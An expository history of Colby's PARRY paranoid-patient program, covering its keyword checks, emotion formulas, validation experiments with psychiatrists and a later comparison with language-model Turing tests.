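Weizenbaum's purpose is less certain. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that he wanted a platform for studying how people interpret a conversation with a machine, and that DOCTOR was only an example. The evidence includes the title of the 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" such communication, and a draft outline of experiments that Weizenbaum never carried out. He later explained that he chose a psychotherapist because a psychiatrist can ask a patient about the San Francisco fishing fleet without the patient concluding that the doctor is ignorant.

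Weizenbaum hoped that ELIZA would eventually build a model of its user's beliefs. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on his programming language, wanted a program with beliefs of its own, so he designed PARRY to play the patient.

### Frank Smith and the bookie

Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) described the first version of the program in *Artificial Paranoia*. They used "paranoid" for a way of thinking dominated by false beliefs that other people intend harm. Their patient, who gives his name as Frank Smith, was not based on any real person. He is 28 and single, works in a post office, lives alone and seldom sees his parents. He is sensitive about sex and about his appearance, family, religion and education. He likes movies and horse racing.

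A few months before the interview, Smith accused a bookie of not paying off a bet and beat him up. Afterwards it occurred to him that bookies pay protection money to the underworld, and that this one might have him injured or killed. He is eager to tell the story, but only to someone who seems interested and unthreatening, so he drops hints to test the interviewer.

Colby and his colleagues wrote two versions of PARRY. In the strong version, Smith believed that the Mafia was spying on him and planning to frame him. In the weak version, he was suspicious and afraid of gangsters but had no such organized beliefs.

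PARRY ran on the time-shared computer at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, and the interviewer typed to it on a teletype. It used 35K of memory, including 14K for data. Colby's group had written nearly all of its replies in advance as whole sentences, though the program could insert a topic into some of them. PARRY mostly chose among these sentences, whereas ELIZA built many of its replies from the other person's words.

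### The order of the search

PARRY searched each remark for signs of danger before trying to answer it. It ran a fixed series of checks and stopped at the first that found something. The examples below come from the 1971 paper and from *The Processes of the Model* (1973), a draft chapter for Colby's book on the program.

| Check | What the program looked for | Example of a remark | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
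| 1 | A suggestion that the patient is mentally ill | "Do you think you might be paranoid?" | A line such as "I think I know what you doctors are up to" |
| 2 | The Mafia, or words linked to it | "Do you ever have the feeling you are being watched?" | "They know me" |
| 3 | A sensitive subject | A question about his sex life | "My sex life is my own business" |
| 4 | A topic that leads toward the Mafia | "Do you place bets on the horses?" | "Gambling is bad business" |
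| 5 | The relationship between the two speakers | "I understand you" | "I'm glad you do" |

A suggestion of illness therefore took priority over everything else in the remark. The program treated the remark as ordinary conversation only if all five checks failed.

The program had no parser and relied on keywords. For the first check, it looked only for "you" together with a word from a list that included "paranoid". Questions about Smith usually combined "you" or "your" with a topic, so the program could treat "you work" and "your occupation" as the same thing. This could have led it to confuse "Where do your parents live?" with "Where do you live?" Colby's group avoided the problem by putting "parents" before "residence" in the data, so the program found "parents" first.

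Remarks about the relationship were harder to interpret, because the same words in a different order can mean the opposite. The program collected "I", "you", "me" and any words expressing an attitude, and used their order to work out who felt what about whom. It could recognize that "You are afraid of me", "I frighten you" and "I make you afraid" mean the same thing, and that "I believe you" is friendly while "I believe you are wrong" is not. It often failed on sentences with more than one clause, since it could attach a word in one clause to a topic in another.

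Interviewers also typed fragments such as "Why not?" The program first looked for a new topic in the fragment. If it found none, it checked whether the words fitted a follow-up question that Colby's group had expected after PARRY's last answer, and then whether they fitted the last topic.

### From horses to the Mafia

The fourth check used what Colby called flare concepts, topics connected more or less closely with Smith's main fear. The program stored them as a chain:

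```
Horses → Horseracing → Bookies → Gangsters → Rackets → Mafia
                          ↑          ↑
                      Gambling     Police
```

Each concept had a weight, lowest for horses and highest for the Mafia. If a remark contained several of these concepts, the program responded to the heaviest. The program had a short story for most concepts, and after telling one, it prompted the interviewer toward the next. In one of the 1971 interviews, the interviewer asks about hobbies, and Smith says he likes movies and horse races. The interviewer asks about betting, then about bookies. Smith says that bookies can't be trusted and describes the fight. When the interviewer remarks that gangsters can be rough, Smith answers, "Some criminals are highly organized."

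The strong version stored its beliefs about the Mafia as an ordered list of statements. When the interviewer first touched on the subject, the program printed the first statement and marked its place so that it could return to the list after a change of topic. It gave Smith's job or age only when asked.

PARRY could also use its stored beliefs to answer some questions about its own statements. But suppose it had just printed "They know about me" and the interviewer asked "Where do they know about you?" The stored belief did not include a place. PARRY could still match "know about you" to its last statement, so it treated the topic as unchanged and printed the next statement on that topic, "They know who I am." An interviewer could easily take this as the reply of an anxious man who had not listened to the question.

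The two versions gave different answers at the end of the chain. Asked "Are you connected with the Mafia?", the weak version answered "Racketeers do anything they want", which avoided the frightening word "Mafia". The strong version answered "You know, they know me." Further questions produced the claim that the Mafia spied on Smith and wanted false evidence to frame him.

### Fear, anger and mistrust

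PARRY represented the patient's emotional state with three numbers, called Fear, Anger and Mistrust. Fear went up when a remark suggested physical danger, and Anger went up when it suggested humiliation or control. Mistrust went up whenever either of the others did. Fear and Anger ran from 0 to 20, and each began an interview at 0 or 10. Mistrust began at 0 or 15.

A provocation did not add a fixed number of points. It closed a fraction of the gap between the current level and 20:

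```
new Anger    = old Anger + r × (20 − old Anger)
new Mistrust = old Mistrust + 0.5 × r × (20 − old Mistrust)
```

Fear followed the same rule as Anger. The fraction r depended on the remark. According to *The Processes of the Model*, r for Anger was 0.3 when a question implied that the patient was mentally ill and 0.5 when a statement did, because a statement is more direct. The question would therefore raise Anger from 0 to 6, or from 10 to 13, so the same insult had less effect when Anger was already high.

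The two documents differ slightly in their arithmetic. The 1973 chapter describes 0.3 as a fraction of the current level, but then Anger could never rise from 0, so the 1971 rule makes more sense. Read literally, the 1971 formula for Mistrust multiplies by the level of Fear or Anger itself. If that level were 10 and there were no Mistrust so far, the formula would add 100 points on a scale that ends at 20. The version above uses r instead, which is presumably what Colby and colleagues meant.

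After every exchange Anger fell by 1 point, Fear by 0.3 and Mistrust by only 0.05. Mistrust also had a floor, which each provocation raised by 0.1 × r × (20 − old floor), so an interviewer who had frightened or offended the patient could not fully regain his trust. If a patient begins with Anger and Mistrust at 0 and hears the question about being paranoid, Anger rises to 6 and returns to 0 after six harmless exchanges. Mistrust rises to 3 and its floor to 0.6, so Mistrust takes 48 harmless exchanges to fall to 0.6 and can go no lower.

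Fear also had temporary minimums of 3 during talk of the flare concepts and 5 while the patient was describing his beliefs about the Mafia. By 1973 the program also searched its own replies for frightening topics, and finding one raised Fear slightly, which the chapter describes as the model frightening itself.

Colby and colleagues admitted that they had chosen the numbers somewhat arbitrarily for this one imaginary patient. Their theory of paranoia required only that Anger fade quickly, Fear slowly and Mistrust hardly at all.

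### How the levels chose a reply

For ordinary remarks, the program checked Fear first, then Anger. If Fear was high, it answered a question with a question about the interviewer's motives, such as "Why do you want to know?", and a statement with an anxious line such as "You are making me nervous." If Fear was extremely high, it ended the interview. If Fear was moderate or low but Anger was high, it ignored the interviewer's remark and attacked with replies like "Perhaps you are just posing as a doctor." When both were low, it tried to give a reasonable answer.

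The levels also affected the earlier checks. Above one threshold the program refused to discuss the Mafia, and above a somewhat higher one it also refused to discuss the flare concepts. When asked about a sensitive subject, it chose from lists of hostile, defensive, personal or guarded replies according to the level of Mistrust.

Mistrust also affected how the program interpreted a remark. "Bug" can mean an insect or a hidden microphone, and the program took such ambiguous words as references to the Mafia only when Mistrust was above a certain level. A compliment normally calmed the patient, but when Mistrust was high it made him angrier, as if he thought the interviewer was trying to pacify him.

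The levels took time to fall, so an insult could influence the next several replies, including those to harmless remarks. This made the program seem to remember the insult, and ELIZA had nothing comparable. PARRY's replies depended on only one or two thresholds for each variable, because Colby and colleagues thought a finer scale would make little difference to the wording.

### An interview in six remarks

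In one of the 1971 interviews, the strong version starts with Fear very high. The interviewer first asks whether the law is after Smith. The question touches on the police, one of the flare concepts, and the program answers with one of its hints, "The law should get those Italian crooks."

The interviewer follows the hint and asks, "Do you mean the Mafia?" The program prints, "Let's talk about something else," though it would have begun its story if its fear had been lower. In the third remark, the interviewer asks whether Smith is afraid of the Mafia, and the program replies, "I'd rather not discuss it." Fear falls by only 0.3 after each exchange, so lowering it by 3 points would take ten exchanges on a neutral subject.

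But the interviewer then says, "Perhaps you are paranoid about them." The word "paranoid" sets off the first check, so the program does not go on to check "them". Fear, Anger and Mistrust all go up, and it answers, "You want to keep me in the hospital." The fifth remark makes things worse by stating that mentally ill people should be in the hospital. The program replies, "I know you are going to try to give me electric shock."

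Colby and colleagues described these changes without printing the levels. If Anger was at 0 before the fourth remark, the fraction of 0.5 for a statement would give:

```
Fourth remark     0 + 0.5 × (20 − 0)  = 10
Fades by 1                               9
Fifth remark      9 + 0.5 × (20 − 9)  = 14.5
Fades by 1                              13.5
```

The interviewer then types "No we will not do that" to reassure the patient, but the levels are now so high that the program prints "Bye" and stops accepting English.

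In another interview, the strong version did tell its story, and the interviewer asked, "Are you sure of all this?" Until then Anger had been very low. The question raised Fear, Anger and Mistrust, and the program replied, "You don't believe me?" It then checked the interviewer's answer for some form of yes. The answer, "I am doing my best", did not count as one, so the program printed an empty line to represent silence. A few remarks later, the interviewer apologized and the program replied, "Forget the excuses, you guys are all alike." Even so, the interviewer brought the conversation back to the Mafia.

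### When the program did not understand

Often none of the checks found anything, and PARRY did not recognize the remark as an ordinary question. If it was partway through a story, it then usually printed the next line. Otherwise it gave a vague reply, such as "Well, I don't know."

After Smith described his fight with the bookie, the interviewer asked whether the bookie had got even with him. The program could not interpret the question, so it moved to the next topic in its chain of concepts, from "bookies" to "gangsters", and printed "No one has any power over gangsters." The line could still pass for a frightened man's indirect answer.

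The same line appeared later in an interview with a psychiatrist who took part in Colby's tests without knowing that the patient might be a program. *Validation* (1974), another draft chapter, prints the conversation with the comments the psychiatrist made as he typed. He asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld and got the line about gangsters. He noticed the non-sequitur but thought the patient might have become so defensive that he had decided not to answer directly.

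Just before this, the psychiatrist had typed a rambling sentence of more than thirty words asking about the patient's contact with the underworld. The program answered, "I try to avoid the underworld." The psychiatrist said this definitely felt paranoid, because the patient avoided a direct answer and gave no details. Sengers, in *Wallowing in the Quagmire of Language*, gives a simpler explanation. The question was far too long for the program to understand, and the program had no details to give because the programmers had to write every sentence in advance. Sengers concludes that much of PARRY's realism came from the limits of its language processing rather than from its theory of paranoia.

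Colby's group knew about this effect and used it. They wrote in 1971 that a person looking for threats tends to ignore the context of a threatening word, which suited a program that could recognize little except single words. They also gave the patient what they called a one-track mind, so that a sudden return to gangsters would look like rigidity, a typical feature of paranoia. *The Processes of the Model* states that in such cases the rigidity resulted from "linguistic non-comprehension" and not from the paranoid processes. The chapter does not estimate how often this happened, so a reader of an interview can't always tell which replies came from the theory.

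ELIZA and PARRY both played characters that excused their ignorance. A therapist can ask questions without knowing anything about the subject, and a suspicious patient can refuse to answer. ELIZA could return every question to the other person, but PARRY's role was harder in this respect because a patient has to have an age, a job and a reason for being in the hospital. This is why so much of PARRY was data.

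PARRY's suspicious character could not explain all of its odd replies. In the same interview, the psychiatrist asked "How do you mean?" and PARRY replied "Shouldn't I be?" The psychiatrist commented that the question had not worked too well. Sengers quotes another conversation, first published by a critic, in which the interviewer asks whether the patient will be able to pay rent and buy food after leaving the hospital. PARRY answers, "It's about eight o'clock," which is a mistake rather than an evasion.

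PARRY used each prepared reply only once. When it ran out of replies on a subject, it asked to change the subject, and when it ran out of ways to ask, it ended the interview. If the interviewer kept typing the signal for silence, it eventually replied, "I have had enough of this."

PARRY was also sensitive to typing errors. A number or a slash made it print "Bad input; try again", whereas ELIZA crashed. In the tests, Sylvia Weber read the psychiatrists' remarks before the program received them and retyped any with misspellings or forbidden characters. She did not change the program's replies.

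### The version of 1974

By 1974 PARRY had two main parts, one that recognized what the interviewer had said and one that decided how to respond. In 1971 the program always answered "Hello" with "Hi", but in the later version the reply depended on its emotional levels, its beliefs and intentions, and a picture of the interviewer that it built up during the conversation.

The recognizer no longer depended on single keywords. Colby, Parkinson and Faught (1974), in *Pattern-Matching Rules for the Recognition of Natural Language Dialogue Expressions*, explain that it transformed a remark in stages until it matched one of the stored abstract patterns, completely or approximately. The new recognizer could drop words, whether or not it knew them, and still find a match, while SIR needed a sentence to fit one of its forms exactly.

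An interviewer might type "Well, could you tell me what it was that brought you to the hospital?" Most of these words add nothing to the question. A program that discards them and reduces the rest to something like "what bring you hospital" needs only one pattern for many wordings. But it may also discard a word that matters. "What almost brought you to the hospital?" would match the same pattern if the program ignored "almost".

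Colby's group thought the method could work for any program that accepted English, because the patterns did not depend on the patient being paranoid. A program on a new subject would still have needed its own patterns.

### PARRY and the Doctor

On 18 September 1972, PARRY exchanged messages with a version of ELIZA running the DOCTOR script. Cerf (1973) published the conversation in *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*, dated 21 January 1973, to entertain people working on the ARPANET, the network that later grew into the internet. The two programs exchanged messages again at a computer communications conference in October 1972.

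The other program was almost certainly not Weizenbaum's own, because the computer that ran the original ELIZA was never connected to the ARPANET, as Lane and colleagues explain. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company that built much of the network, had written a close copy in LISP, and that version spread across the network. ELIZAGen's *PARRY Parries Again* notes that Cosell's program can be run again, so it should now be possible to repeat the session with something close to the original pair.

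The Doctor began the conversation by asking about PARRY's problems. PARRY answered that people got on its nerves sometimes. The Doctor said it was not sure it understood fully, and PARRY told it to pay more attention. The Doctor replied, "Suppose you should pay more attention." PARRY answered, "You're entitled to your own opinion", and the Doctor asked, "What makes you think I am entitled to my own opinion?"

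The Doctor made its last two replies mostly out of PARRY's words, changing "you're" to "I am" and "your" to "my" in the second. PARRY's replies were sentences its programmers had written for a patient annoyed with his psychiatrist. They fit the conversation because the Doctor was repeating what PARRY had just said.

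## What did the tests with psychiatrists show?

While they were building PARRY, Colby and his colleagues invited dozens of psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to interview it. Over about a year, all but three judged it paranoid. The other three diagnosed brain damage because the program had misunderstood them and given irrelevant replies. In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) described these trials as useful but too lenient and reported the first of several stricter experiments.

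Colby's team did not want to begin by asking judges to spot the computer, because they had learned that a judge who knows a program is involved asks questions meant to expose it and neglects those a psychiatrist would ask a patient. They had also found that ordinary judges could not tell a program with limited English from a person who joked or otherwise refused to converse normally.

Colby's group adapted an extended version of the Turing test proposed by Robert Abelson. Suppose judges read typed answers from a man and a woman and correctly identify the woman 70 percent of the time. A program that imitates the man then takes his place without the judges knowing. If they now identify the woman 90 percent of the time, the program is "too male", and if they do so 55 percent of the time, it is not male enough. From either result, the programmer can tell which way to change the program. Colby's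 group asked judges to rate paranoia on a scale instead of identifying sex.

### Eight interviews by teletype

Eight experienced psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a patient on a locked ward whose doctors had diagnosed paranoia. Half interviewed PARRY first. A computer between the two teletypes stored each message and typed it out at a steady speed, so the typing rhythm could not reveal which was the program. The psychiatrists knew that a computer was passing the messages. Nobody told them until afterwards that one of the two might be a program, though some suspected it. Three interviewed the strong version of PARRY, which simulated a delusion that the Mafia was after it, and five interviewed the weak version, which simulated only suspicion.

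The human patients were harder to arrange. The group kept two ready for each session, but some sessions still fell through because a patient refused or was unable to take part. Colby sat beside the patient and typed for him if necessary. According to *Validation*, there were three patients, one of whom gave six of the eight interviews with "paranoid patients". On that count, the tests compared PARRY mainly with one person. The 1971 report instead has four patients, one of whom took part four times.

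After every reply, the psychiatrist typed two ratings from 0 to 9, one for how paranoid that reply was and one for the patient so far. Hilf sat with the psychiatrist and recorded any comments on tape. One psychiatrist, talking to the strong version, gave the patient a 5 after each of the first four replies and a 6 after the fifth. The next reply was "Do you know how the underworld operates?" He raised the patient's rating to 9 and kept it there until the end, although he gave several of the later replies only a 1 or a 2. A psychiatrist who talked to the weak version described a terse, guarded man who was moderately paranoid.

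One of the human patients believed that the Hell's Angels motorcycle gang was hunting him. When a psychiatrist asked what would help, he replied that he was getting sleepy, and that "the number one guy" always had four and five letters in his last name. Another psychiatrist who interviewed him remarked during the conversation that he seemed "somewhat like a put-on".

### Two versions and one average

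To get opinions from psychiatrists they did not know, the group also picked 105 names at random from the directory of the American Psychiatric Association and sent each person three transcripts to rate. Two were one psychiatrist's interviews with PARRY and with a paranoid patient. The third was an interview with a patient who was not paranoid, included to check whether any conversation by teletype would look paranoid. Thirty-three psychiatrists returned ratings, without knowing that a computer was involved, and almost all of them gave the third patient zeros.

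With the eight interviewers, this made 41 judges who had compared PARRY with a paranoid patient. The table adds up their final ratings.

| Version of PARRY | PARRY more paranoid | Equal | Patient more paranoid | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 | 24 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 20 | 41 |

Colby and colleagues left out the ties and used the bottom row. Fifteen of the remaining 35 judges, or 43 percent, thought PARRY was the more paranoid. They argued that this was close enough to an even split to support the claim that PARRY was a good simulation of a paranoid patient.

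The other two rows make that hard to accept. Leaving out ties, 11 of 13 judges found the strong version more paranoid than the patient, but only 4 of 22 found the weak version more paranoid. Judges could usually tell either version from a patient by how paranoid it seemed. The total is near half because the strong version was too paranoid and the weak version was not paranoid enough, and the two errors roughly cancel.

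A second measure has the same problem. The group ranked each judge's ratings of all the individual replies in both interviews and calculated whether PARRY's tended to rank higher than the patient's. A score of zero meant that the two sets were evenly mixed. The average over the 41 judges was −0.022, but the scores varied more than they would have if the judges had seen no difference. Their standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was 1.68 instead of about 1, mainly because the strong version scored above zero and the weak version below.

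Two of the experiment's results did favour PARRY. Psychiatrists who had no reason to suspect a program rated it as paranoid and gave the ordinary patient zeros. When Colby's group changed the program's settings to make it more paranoid, the ratings moved in that direction. The group stressed that either result could have gone the other way, which would have left them with no claim to success.

### Which one is the computer?

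*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes the group's next experiment. They sent pairs of transcripts from the eight interviews to 100 more psychiatrists. This time they explained that one of the two patients was a computer model and asked which.

They printed an example of each kind. In one, the patient says he believes the Hell's Angels "have a contract out for my death". He says his parents told him not to worry, and after that the threats got worse. He wants to fight "a war with guns and knives", but says the doctor won't allow it. In the other, a patient called Harold Smith is upset because people stare at him. He says he went to the track at Bay Meadows a while back and that there is a lot of crooked gambling there. Asked whether other things upset him, he answers only "Yes." Asked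 how he likes the hospital, he says he doesn't communicate very much with others.

Anyone who has read how PARRY chose its replies will probably recognize Harold Smith as the program, but few psychiatrists in 1972 had seen a program like it. Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 correctly identified the program.

Colby and Hilf expected critics to say that psychiatrists know patients but not computers, so they sent the same transcripts to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. Sixty-seven replied, and 32 were right. Psychiatrists had scored 51 percent and computer scientists 48 percent, so neither group did better than chance.

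### What 21 out of 41 can and cannot prove

Colby and Hilf wanted to know how psychiatrists in general would do, so they calculated a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values that fit the sample reasonably well. For the 41 psychiatrists the calculation is:

```
share who were right    p = 21 / 41 = 0.512
standard error          √( p × (1 − p) / 41 )
                        = √( 0.512 × 0.488 / 41 ) = 0.078
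interval                0.512 ± 1.96 × 0.078
                        = 0.359 to 0.665
```

The standard error estimates how much the result would typically vary from one sample of 41 to another. About 95 percent of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which is why the calculation uses 1.96.

The interval, 36 to 67 percent, includes 50 percent, so the result is consistent with every psychiatrist guessing. It is also consistent with many of them being able to recognize the program. If 30 percent always recognized it and the other 70 percent guessed and were right half the time, 30 + 35 = 65 percent of the answers would be right, which is still inside the interval.

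An experiment this small would usually miss a modest ability to pick the right transcript. By the conventional standard, 28 of the 41 psychiatrists would have had to be right to rule out guessing. If 60 percent of all psychiatrists would have picked the right transcript, a sample of 41 would reach 28 correct answers less than one time in five.

Colby and Hilf took some comfort in 1973 in having found no difference. Statistical tests, they wrote, are "somewhat biased" towards finding one. They cited the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose argument applies mostly to large samples, where almost any two groups turn out to differ slightly. With 41 judges, the greater risk is that a test will miss a real difference.

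The interval is probably also too narrow. It was calculated as if the 41 answers were independent, but the psychiatrists judged at most eight pairs of transcripts. If one pair happened to make the program easy to identify, everybody who received it would tend to be right, and another eight interviews might have given quite different figures. The psychiatrists who replied may also have differed from the 59 who didn't.

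### PARRY's sentences in random order

The strongest evidence about the machine question came from RANDOM-PARRY, a program that Colby's group built to perform badly. It replied with a random sentence from PARRY's stock each time, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it. The group paired the transcripts with interviews of real patients and sent them to 200 psychiatrists, again asking the machine question.

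Sixty-nine replied, of whom 34 were right and 35 were wrong. They did no better with a program that ignored every question than other psychiatrists had done with PARRY. (The interval that Colby printed, 39 to 63 percent, belongs to the 35 wrong answers. For the 34 right ones it is about 37 to 61, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

Colby concluded that a test is probably weak if a poor model passes it. PARRY read each remark, adjusted its fear and anger, and chose a reply to fit. RANDOM-PARRY did none of this and got the same result, so the machine question gives no evidence that these steps made PARRY more lifelike.

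It is less obvious why random sentences did so well. The psychiatrists did notice something odd. When asked to rate the replies for "thought disorder", meaning disconnected or illogical thinking, they gave RANDOM-PARRY an average of 5.95 and the human patients 2.99, one of the largest differences in any of the experiments.

A judge who notices a difference may still not know which transcript is the machine's. A psychiatrist who reads a string of disconnected replies may decide that a program is failing to follow the conversation, or that a patient is very ill. If about half the psychiatrists reach each conclusion, about half will be right. They were used to patients who don't answer the question, but had hardly any experience of programs that do the same. RANDOM-PARRY's sentences were also all in character, because people had written them as the lines of a suspicious man in a hospital.

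### Asking about twelve symptoms

Colby preferred what he called the dimension question, in which judges rate both patients on several scales. He wanted to improve the program, and knowing whether judges could spot it would not tell him what to change. The group sent pairs of transcripts to another 400 randomly chosen psychiatrists. It divided twelve scales of the kind psychiatrists apply to patients among three groups of judges, so that each judge rated every reply on four. About 40 psychiatrists ended up using each scale.

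Here are the differences between PARRY's average rating and the patients'.

| Scale | PARRY compared with the patients |
|---|---|
| Mistrust | 2.1 higher |
| Failure to comprehend language | 1.5 higher |
| Thought disorder | 1.5 higher |
| Suspiciousness | 1.5 higher |
| Bizarreness | 1.2 higher |
| Anger | 0.9 higher |
| Delusions | 1.6 lower |
| Ideas of reference | No reliable difference |
| Organic brain syndrome | No reliable difference |
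| Fear | No reliable difference |
| Depression | No reliable difference |
| Mania | No reliable difference |

Ideas of reference are beliefs that chance events or remarks are about oneself. Organic brain syndrome was a term for confusion with a physical cause, such as an injury. The three clinicians in the informal trials had diagnosed roughly this. The judges did not reliably agree about depression and mania, so the ratings on those two scales mean little.

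Psychiatrists could therefore describe seven ways in which the computer and the human patient differed, even though similar psychiatrists could not say which was the computer. None of the seven differences is likely to be due to chance, since even the least certain, in bizarreness, was more than three times its standard error.

The differences between PARRY and the real patients also make sense. PARRY often misunderstood remarks, and the judges noticed. It was more suspicious and mistrustful than the patients, perhaps because its designers had designed it to do little besides detect threats. The patients had richer false beliefs, but five of the eight original interviews were with PARRY's weak version, which had no organized delusions. That may account for much of the difference on that scale.

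Colby and Hilf concluded that they should improve PARRY's understanding of language and then repeat the ratings to see whether the change had helped and by how much. Asking judges to identify the machine could not have shown them this, because a program's rating for failure to comprehend can fall from 2.2 to 1.5 while judges still guess correctly only 50 percent of the time.

### How much better was PARRY than random sentences?

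The psychiatrists who judged RANDOM-PARRY also rated it on four of the scales, so it can be compared with the ordinary version. The first two columns of figures in the table show how far the average rating was above that of the human patients in the same experiment.

| Scale | PARRY | RANDOM-PARRY | Reliable difference between the programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought disorder | 1.5 | 3.0 | Yes |
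| Bizarreness | 1.2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Failure to comprehend language | 1.5 | 2.3 | No |
| Organic brain syndrome | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |

On the first two scales PARRY was much closer to the patients, so its rules for choosing a reply made the conversation more coherent and less strange. This is the best evidence from any of the tests that the program's machinery was useful.

Colby and Hilf wrote that PARRY was significantly better than the random version on the first three scales. Their own figures support this only for thought disorder and bizarreness. On failure to comprehend, the scale most relevant to whether PARRY understood English, PARRY was rated about 2.2 and the random version about 2.8. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

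The experiment was too small to settle whether psychiatrists could notice PARRY's understanding of English at all. Only about 25 psychiatrists rated the random version, and they read just two interviews. The difference was in PARRY's favour, but its 95 percent interval runs from roughly a quarter of a point in the random version's favour to about one and a half points in PARRY's. The result therefore doesn't show that PARRY understood no more than a random choice of sentences, just as 21 out of 41 doesn't prove that nobody could tell.

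Colby wrote in *Validation* that PARRY needed no changes for organic brain syndrome (the last row of the table) because its ratings matched the patients'. But RANDOM-PARRY's ratings matched them too. By the reasoning he had applied to the machine question, a scale on which random sentences do as well as a human patient is too insensitive to support his conclusion.

### Did PARRY pass the Turing test?

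None of the experiments was the Turing test, although people often describe PARRY as the first program to pass it. In Turing's game, the judge knows that one of the two respondents is a machine and can ask anything to find out which. The eight psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY could ask anything, but nobody had told them to look for a machine. The psychiatrists and computer scientists who had to find the machine only read transcripts of other people's interviews.

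An interviewer who suspected a program could have asked Harold Smith to add two numbers, explain a joke, or repeat his last sentence backwards. A psychiatrist conducting an ordinary interview has no reason to ask for any of these, and someone reading a transcript can't ask questions. The group prevented such questions by not telling the interviewers about the program, which was sensible if they wanted ratings of paranoia.

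Colby and Hilf wrote in their 1972 paper that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computer science who conducted the interviews themselves. They said their 1971 model "would not pass such a stringent test" because of its limited grasp of language and ideas. Colby later explained that they had not tried this test because he thought it would need a great many judges. He also thought that even if every judge spotted the program, he would not know what had given it away unless he studied how they did it.

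Popular accounts often combine two experiments when they say that 33 psychiatrists tried to pick out the computer from transcripts and were right 48 percent of the time. In the first experiment, the 33 psychiatrists rated how paranoid the patients were and did not know there was a computer to pick out. The 48 percent matches a result from a year later, when 32 of 67 computer scientists answered correctly. The experiments are easy to mix up because the number 41 occurs in both. The first had 41 judges (8 interviewers and 33 readers), and in the second, 41 of the 100 new psychiatrists replied.

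### Turing tests with language models

Researchers have since run the kind of test that Colby thought would take too much effort. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had each judge type to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. The judge knew that one was a program, could ask anything, and then had to decide which was the person.

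Jones and Bergen tested three language models and included a version of ELIZA for comparison. The judges mistook ELIZA for the person 23 percent of the time. If they had been guessing, the figure would have been about 50 percent, so this test could detect a poor program, unlike the machine question in Colby's experiments. Still, 23 percent is surprisingly high for a program that turns people's sentences back into questions.

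OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025 that much stronger ones have since replaced, did far better. The judges picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56 percent, which was not reliably different from chance, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given only minimal instructions, got 21 percent, slightly less than ELIZA.

Much of GPT-4.5's success came from the persona in its prompt. Jones and Bergen had told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they left out the persona, judges took GPT-4.5 for the person only 36 percent of the time.

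## Did PARRY explain paranoia or only imitate it?

The psychiatrists' ratings measured how closely PARRY's conversation resembled a patient's, but Colby offered the program as an explanation of paranoid thinking. He wrote in *Validation* that an explanation requires stricter tests than a program for training students, which needs only a simple check that students learn from it.

Colby believed that paranoid talk, however odd it sounds, comes from an organised system of rules for interpreting remarks and choosing replies. If a program follows such rules and its replies resemble those of real patients, the rules are one possible explanation of how the patients produce theirs. He didn't claim that the patients used the same rules. In a passage of his book on PARRY that Sengers quotes, he called the program's structure "an imagined theoretical analogue" of unknown processes.

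By 1974 people had interviewed PARRY thousands of times over the ARPANET, and colleagues and students had raised many objections. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1974) replied to the ones he considered serious. He began by conceding that any model simplifies. PARRY had a perfect memory, for example, because Colby did not think forgetting had much to do with paranoia.

### A theory about humiliation

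Colby's theory begins with a person who already judges himself inadequate in some way. A remark that touches on the inadequacy threatens to humiliate him. To prevent or reduce the humiliation, he looks for bad intentions in other people and turns on them.

The low opinion of oneself is the least obvious step. Colby argued for it by asking why a man would believe that others will ridicule his appearance unless "some part of himself" believes it to be defective (quoted in Sengers). But a man whose classmates mocked a scar on his face may expect more mockery without sharing their opinion of the scar. Sengers objects that Colby was explaining people by hidden thoughts that nobody can check, a practice he criticised in Freud.

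Freud had traced paranoia to an unconscious conflict over homosexuality, and later to love that turns into hate. Colby thought the first theory was inconsistent and hard to test, and the second too incomplete because it left out how the change happens. A programmer can't leave out such steps, or the program won't run. PARRY's formula for Anger is specific enough to be wrong, which is an advantage over "love turns into hate". But its fractions were largely arbitrary, and nobody had measured them in a real patient.

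The program also left out part of the theory. It had numbers for Smith's Fear, Anger and Mistrust, but none for his low opinion of himself. A psychiatrist who thought Smith was too proud to bear criticism, rather than secretly ashamed, could have written the same formula for Anger. So even a perfect match between PARRY and real patients would not have supported shame over pride as the explanation.

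One objection was that Colby had designed PARRY after the fact to fit a few special cases. He replied that the theory also predicted something new, that a person who became less sensitive to humiliation should rely less on paranoid strategies. Therapists could test this by trying desensitisation, a technique that had already worked for anxiety, on paranoid patients. It would be a fair test, since the patients might not improve. Colby reported no such trial in 1974, and PARRY could not replace one. If his group had changed the program so that insults no longer raised Anger, it would have become calmer only because they had written it that way.

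### Same replies, different machinery

Colby's critics also pointed out that two systems can behave alike without working alike. Colby called this "so true as to be an A-I truism". Here are two made-up programs that show the difficulty:

```
Program A    An insult sets ANGER to 6.
             ANGER falls by 1 after each reply.
             Reply rudely whenever ANGER is above 0.

Program B    Keep a record of the conversation.
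             Reply rudely if there is an insult
             among the last six remarks.
```

Both programs reply rudely to an insult and to the next five remarks, and a new insult restarts the count. Nobody typing to them could tell them apart, but only program A has anything like a mood that fades. Finding out which program is running requires looking at the code, and a patient has no code to look at. Colby, borrowing an image from Einstein, compared the problem to explaining how a watch works without opening it.

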